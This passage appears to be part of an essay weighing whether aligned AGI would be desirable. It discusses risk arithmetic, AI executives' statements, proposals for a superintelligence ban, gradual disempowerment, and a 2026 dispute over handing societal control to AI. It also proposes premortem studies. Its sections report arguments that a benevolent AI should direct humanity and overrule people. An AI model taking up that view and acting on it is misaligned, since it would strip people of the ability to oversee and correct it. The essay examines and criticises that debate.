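| Good by a standard that those affected would accept | What people want once they have heard the arguments | Whose consent matters, and whether anyone needs it |

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AGI would prevent half of those deaths, so 300 million more people would die during a ten-year delay. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 300 million/8 billion, or 3.75 percentage points. Someone who also gives equal weight to 72 billion people who might be born later would accept the delay for a reduction of about 0.4 points. If the reduction were two points, this person and someone who counts only people alive today could agree on every forecast and still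 disagree about the delay.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's dispute, the concerned group gave a 38% chance to a future in which people rate their lives very highly, and a 20% chance to an existential catastrophe. Someone who holds both forecasts, and counts every other outcome as no better or worse than a world without AGI, should accept the gamble only if the very good future would be more than about half as good as the catastrophe would be bad (0.20/0.38 ≈ 0.53). Forecasting can't determine that ratio, but the ratio matters less when the forecast risk is low. If the risk fell to 1% and the 38% stayed the same, the good future would need to be only about 3% as good as the catastrophe would be bad.

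Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". If he is right, many people who disagree about values could accept the risk of building AGI. But his forecast depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to make, and even if the risk is small, it is unclear who has the right to accept it for everyone else.

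### The case for building AGI

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalls suggesting in an earlier essay that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development, global peace, and work and meaning. The medical part of this case is the hardest to reject, because people with very different values want fewer children to die of disease. But the earlier essay described a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, so it supports the claim that aligned AGI would be good and doesn't show that trying to build it is worth the danger.

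Amodei also calls the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". Anyone who accepts that is left to discuss only how to get through it well. Yet in the same essay he objects to the belief that doom is inevitable, partly because that belief is self-fulfilling. The belief that the transition is inevitable could be self-fulfilling too, especially if the people who run AI companies hold it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company on November 30, 2026, comes closer to a case for moving quickly. They write that AI is already speeding up science, helping to find treatments and strengthening cyber defences, and that it is imperative to keep building smarter systems. These benefits come from AI that already exists, so they are a better argument for using and improving it than for hurrying towards superintelligence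 (AI far more capable than people). Altman and Brockman could fairly reply that each improvement so far has brought new benefits and that nobody knows where this will stop.

### Conditions and prohibition

Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the thresholds, which could stop a company that failed to show its safeguards worked, but it is a reasonable worry about the evolving limits, because a limit that a company can raise whenever its models improve doesn't really constrain it.

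In October 2025, researchers and public figures launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it. Someone could sign this statement while thinking that superintelligence would be wonderful. They could also support building AGI that only matches people, since the ban would not cover it.

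The signatories and OpenAI both want evidence of safety. While that evidence is missing, OpenAI's proposal would let companies keep building until they reach the next threshold, whereas the ban would make them stop. The case for stopping is that a catastrophe can't be undone and most of the people who would die in it have had no say. Supporters of the ban must accept that some patients may die waiting for treatments that superintelligence would have found. They also require public support, so even a perfectly safe superintelligence would stay banned if the public didn't want it.

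### Objections to AGI as a goal

Some critics think that researchers should not be aiming for AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term gives a false impression of agreement. One person may picture a tireless medical researcher and another a replacement for every office worker, and both will say they want AGI. Definitions of AGI also contain value judgments that look like technical choices. OpenAI's definition, for instance, measures success by economically valuable work.

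Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe another problem they call "generality debt". Developers who promise a tool that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. The group would rather have researchers pursue many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

General-purpose systems have been very good at reaching specific goals, which is a strong argument for some generality. Claude, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose model, and a field that had funded only narrow mathematical tools might not have the proof yet. But this doesn't show that a system able to do every job is a better goal than one that can do mathematics and medicine. Anyone who calls AGI desirable should be able to explain what the extra generality is for.

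### Would alignment be enough?

Developers mostly train today's systems to complete users' tasks well and avoid serious harm. A system could do both perfectly without making society better. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could permanently lose influence over their future even if no AI ever seized power.

Their argument starts from why economies and governments serve people at all. People can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but institutions also need their work. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending, which comes largely from wages, is about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would stop going to workers. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could spend their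 growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. All of this could happen even if developers aligned every AI system with its owner's wishes.

People might see this coming and vote for public ownership or a guaranteed income while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people prosperous, but they would still consider it an enormous loss if people no longer directed the economy. Others might be glad to live that way, so the disagreement is partly about facts and partly about whether comfortable dependence is a bad outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* also rest on the premise that AI progress will be uninterrupted.

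The expectation that people's values will converge may be an even better candidate for an unexamined premise. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing...* that much thinking about alignment rests on an "often-unstated Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. If they would, developers could try to work out that ethics and align AI with it. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, call the axiom optional and doubtful.

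Leibo and colleagues compare the premise of convergence, that people would come to agree if they knew more and thought longer, to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different, equally consistent geometry. They suspect that researchers could likewise drop convergence and keep the rest of AI safety. They would start by asking "How can we live together?" and build systems that follow different norms in different communities, with institutions to manage the conflicts. They cite research in which disagreements about morality and politics persist despite more education, information and time to think.

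Many alignment researchers could answer that they don't need the axiom, because they would be satisfied with an AI that follows instructions and doesn't kill anyone. That is a good defence of their research, but it helps less with the claim that aligned AGI would be good. Anyone who makes that claim still has to explain whose instructions the AGI will follow when people disagree.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

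In the autumn of 2026, AI executives began to argue publicly about what a good future with superintelligence would look like. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force behind society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said people shared this view because they thought it inevitable, not because they thought it good. Ball despises the view and argued that anyone who held it five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now, though he admitted that he could be wrong. In November he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as his personal opinion.

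An employee of a large AI company gave a similar explanation in Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*. He told Teslo that he would not have chosen rule by a benevolent AI, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and such rule would be much better than everyone dying. Someone who thought people could still stop superintelligence would compare AI rule with people staying in charge as well as with extinction, and might like it much less. A belief about inevitability can thus make an outcome seem desirable by removing better alternatives from the comparison.

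Other people favour handing over control for its own sake. According to Teslo, the writer Scott Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. If an AI really wanted what people want and judged better than they did, overruling it would usually give them less of what they wanted. But Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement. Someone who values making their own decisions could also reject the arrangement even if the AI's decisions were certain to be better.

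Mills (2026) reported on November 25, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills listed past remarks by Amodei, including that "life-critical" decisions should eventually go to AI, but also that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

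Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for "efficiency or security". He opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs or to limit how far AI develops more powerful AI by itself. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.

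Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the reply consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community does too. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has rejected Ball's description of a silent consensus. A survey would measure support for a handover more reliably than one writer's estimate.

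Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but many decisions involve both. An AI that sets interest rates or decides which patients get a hospital bed is exercising power by completing a task. Kulveit and colleagues worry that many sensible decisions to automate a task could add up to a loss of control that nobody chose.

In the remarks these reports quote, the executives argued about who should be in charge of superintelligence once it exists, and none proposed leaving it unbuilt. It was writers outside the companies who questioned whether to build it. Mowshowitz thinks that every plan he knows of, except not building superintelligence, either hands control to AI or is at least as bad. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for AGI and that nobody would if given the chance. His prediction could be tested,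 though a fair ballot would have to say what sort of AGI people were voting on and under what conditions.

### A premortem set in 2045

The executives' argument began with leaks and commercial rivalry. A premortem could more deliberately examine the claim that aligned AGI would be good. In the proposed design, eight alignment researchers would take part with a labour economist, a political scientist who studies oil-rich states, a doctor and a trade union organiser. The leader would announce that it is 2045, that every AI system did what its developers intended, that there was no war or other disaster, and that most people think the result is bad. Each participant would spend 20 minutes alone writing down reasons for the bad result. The leader would hand back any answer in which an AI disobeyed, because the scenario rules that out.

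The participants might give reasons like these:

1. Wages collapsed, and governments that no longer needed their citizens' work stopped listening to them. The plan had relied on the premise that institutions will serve people they don't need. Political scientists could look for a similar effect in countries that began to live on oil revenue, by comparing their elections and public services with those of similar countries that kept taxing wages.

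2. Each system served its own client faithfully, and the clients used them against one another. Companies lobbied harder, neighbours sued more often, and everyone spent more on defending themselves. It wasn't true that satisfying each person's requests adds up to a good society. Researchers could have groups of volunteers divide a shared budget, give some groups an AI agent for each member, and compare how well the groups did as a whole.

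3. Developers built in one account of what people would want after enough reflection, and billions of people never came to want it. This is the premise of convergence. To test it, researchers could bring together people from several countries for months of informed discussion. They would measure whether disagreements about values narrowed as much as disagreements about facts, and whether the change lasted a year.

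4. Officials kept the legal right to overrule AI, but they no longer understood its decisions well enough to use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore". The premise here is that a right to intervene amounts to control. Researchers could randomly assign officials to work with or without AI advice for a year, then plant errors in a set of AI recommendations and count how many each group caught.

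5. People were healthier and richer, but they resented that a few companies had made the choice for them. Developers had assumed that people would judge the future only by its results. In a survey experiment, everyone would read the same description of life in 2045. Half would learn that citizens had approved it in a referendum and half that companies had decided, and the gap between their ratings would show how much the process mattered.

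The survey experiment would be the cheapest to run and could be finished within weeks. The comparison of oil states would take longer and might understate the danger, because even a government rich in oil needs soldiers and clerks. None of these studies could show whether a comfortable life with little influence is good enough. But a researcher who learned that officials miss most planted errors might stop counting on a legal right to overrule AI.

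Premortems tend to lower people's confidence in whatever plan they examine, so the same group should also hold one on preventing AGI. Participants would imagine that it is 2045, governments have prevented AGI, and most people regret it. They might write that millions died of diseases AGI would have cured, or that the ban required so much surveillance that people came to hate it. Supporters of a ban also have premises, such as the belief that narrower AI would provide most of the benefits.

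### Writing as someone who would not build AGI

An ideological Turing test could show whether alignment researchers understand people who reject the desirability premise outright. Twelve researchers would each write about 200 words completing the sentence "Nobody should build AGI, even if it can be aligned, because...". Twelve people who hold that view would do the same. Signing the October 2025 statement would not qualify someone, since a signatory might welcome superintelligence once its conditions were met. Everyone would write in a room without access to a language model, and an editor would remove jargon such as "p(doom)", the field's term for the chance of catastrophe.

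Twelve more people who reject AGI would then judge the unsigned statements, as the sceptics would in the depression example. Someone who did not know the writers would list the reasons in each statement.

Suppose nine of the 12 real opponents object that nobody asked the public, but only two of the 12 researchers mention it. If both groups were equally likely to give that reason, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 80 tests. With so few writers, the organisers would miss smaller gaps, and if they compared a dozen reasons, they might well find one large gap by luck. They should therefore write down beforehand which two or three reasons they expect the researchers to leave out.

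If the researchers left out nothing important, their field would at least know the objections. The organisers could then ask each researcher to answer the objection they found hardest, and ask the opponents whether the answer deals with what they meant.
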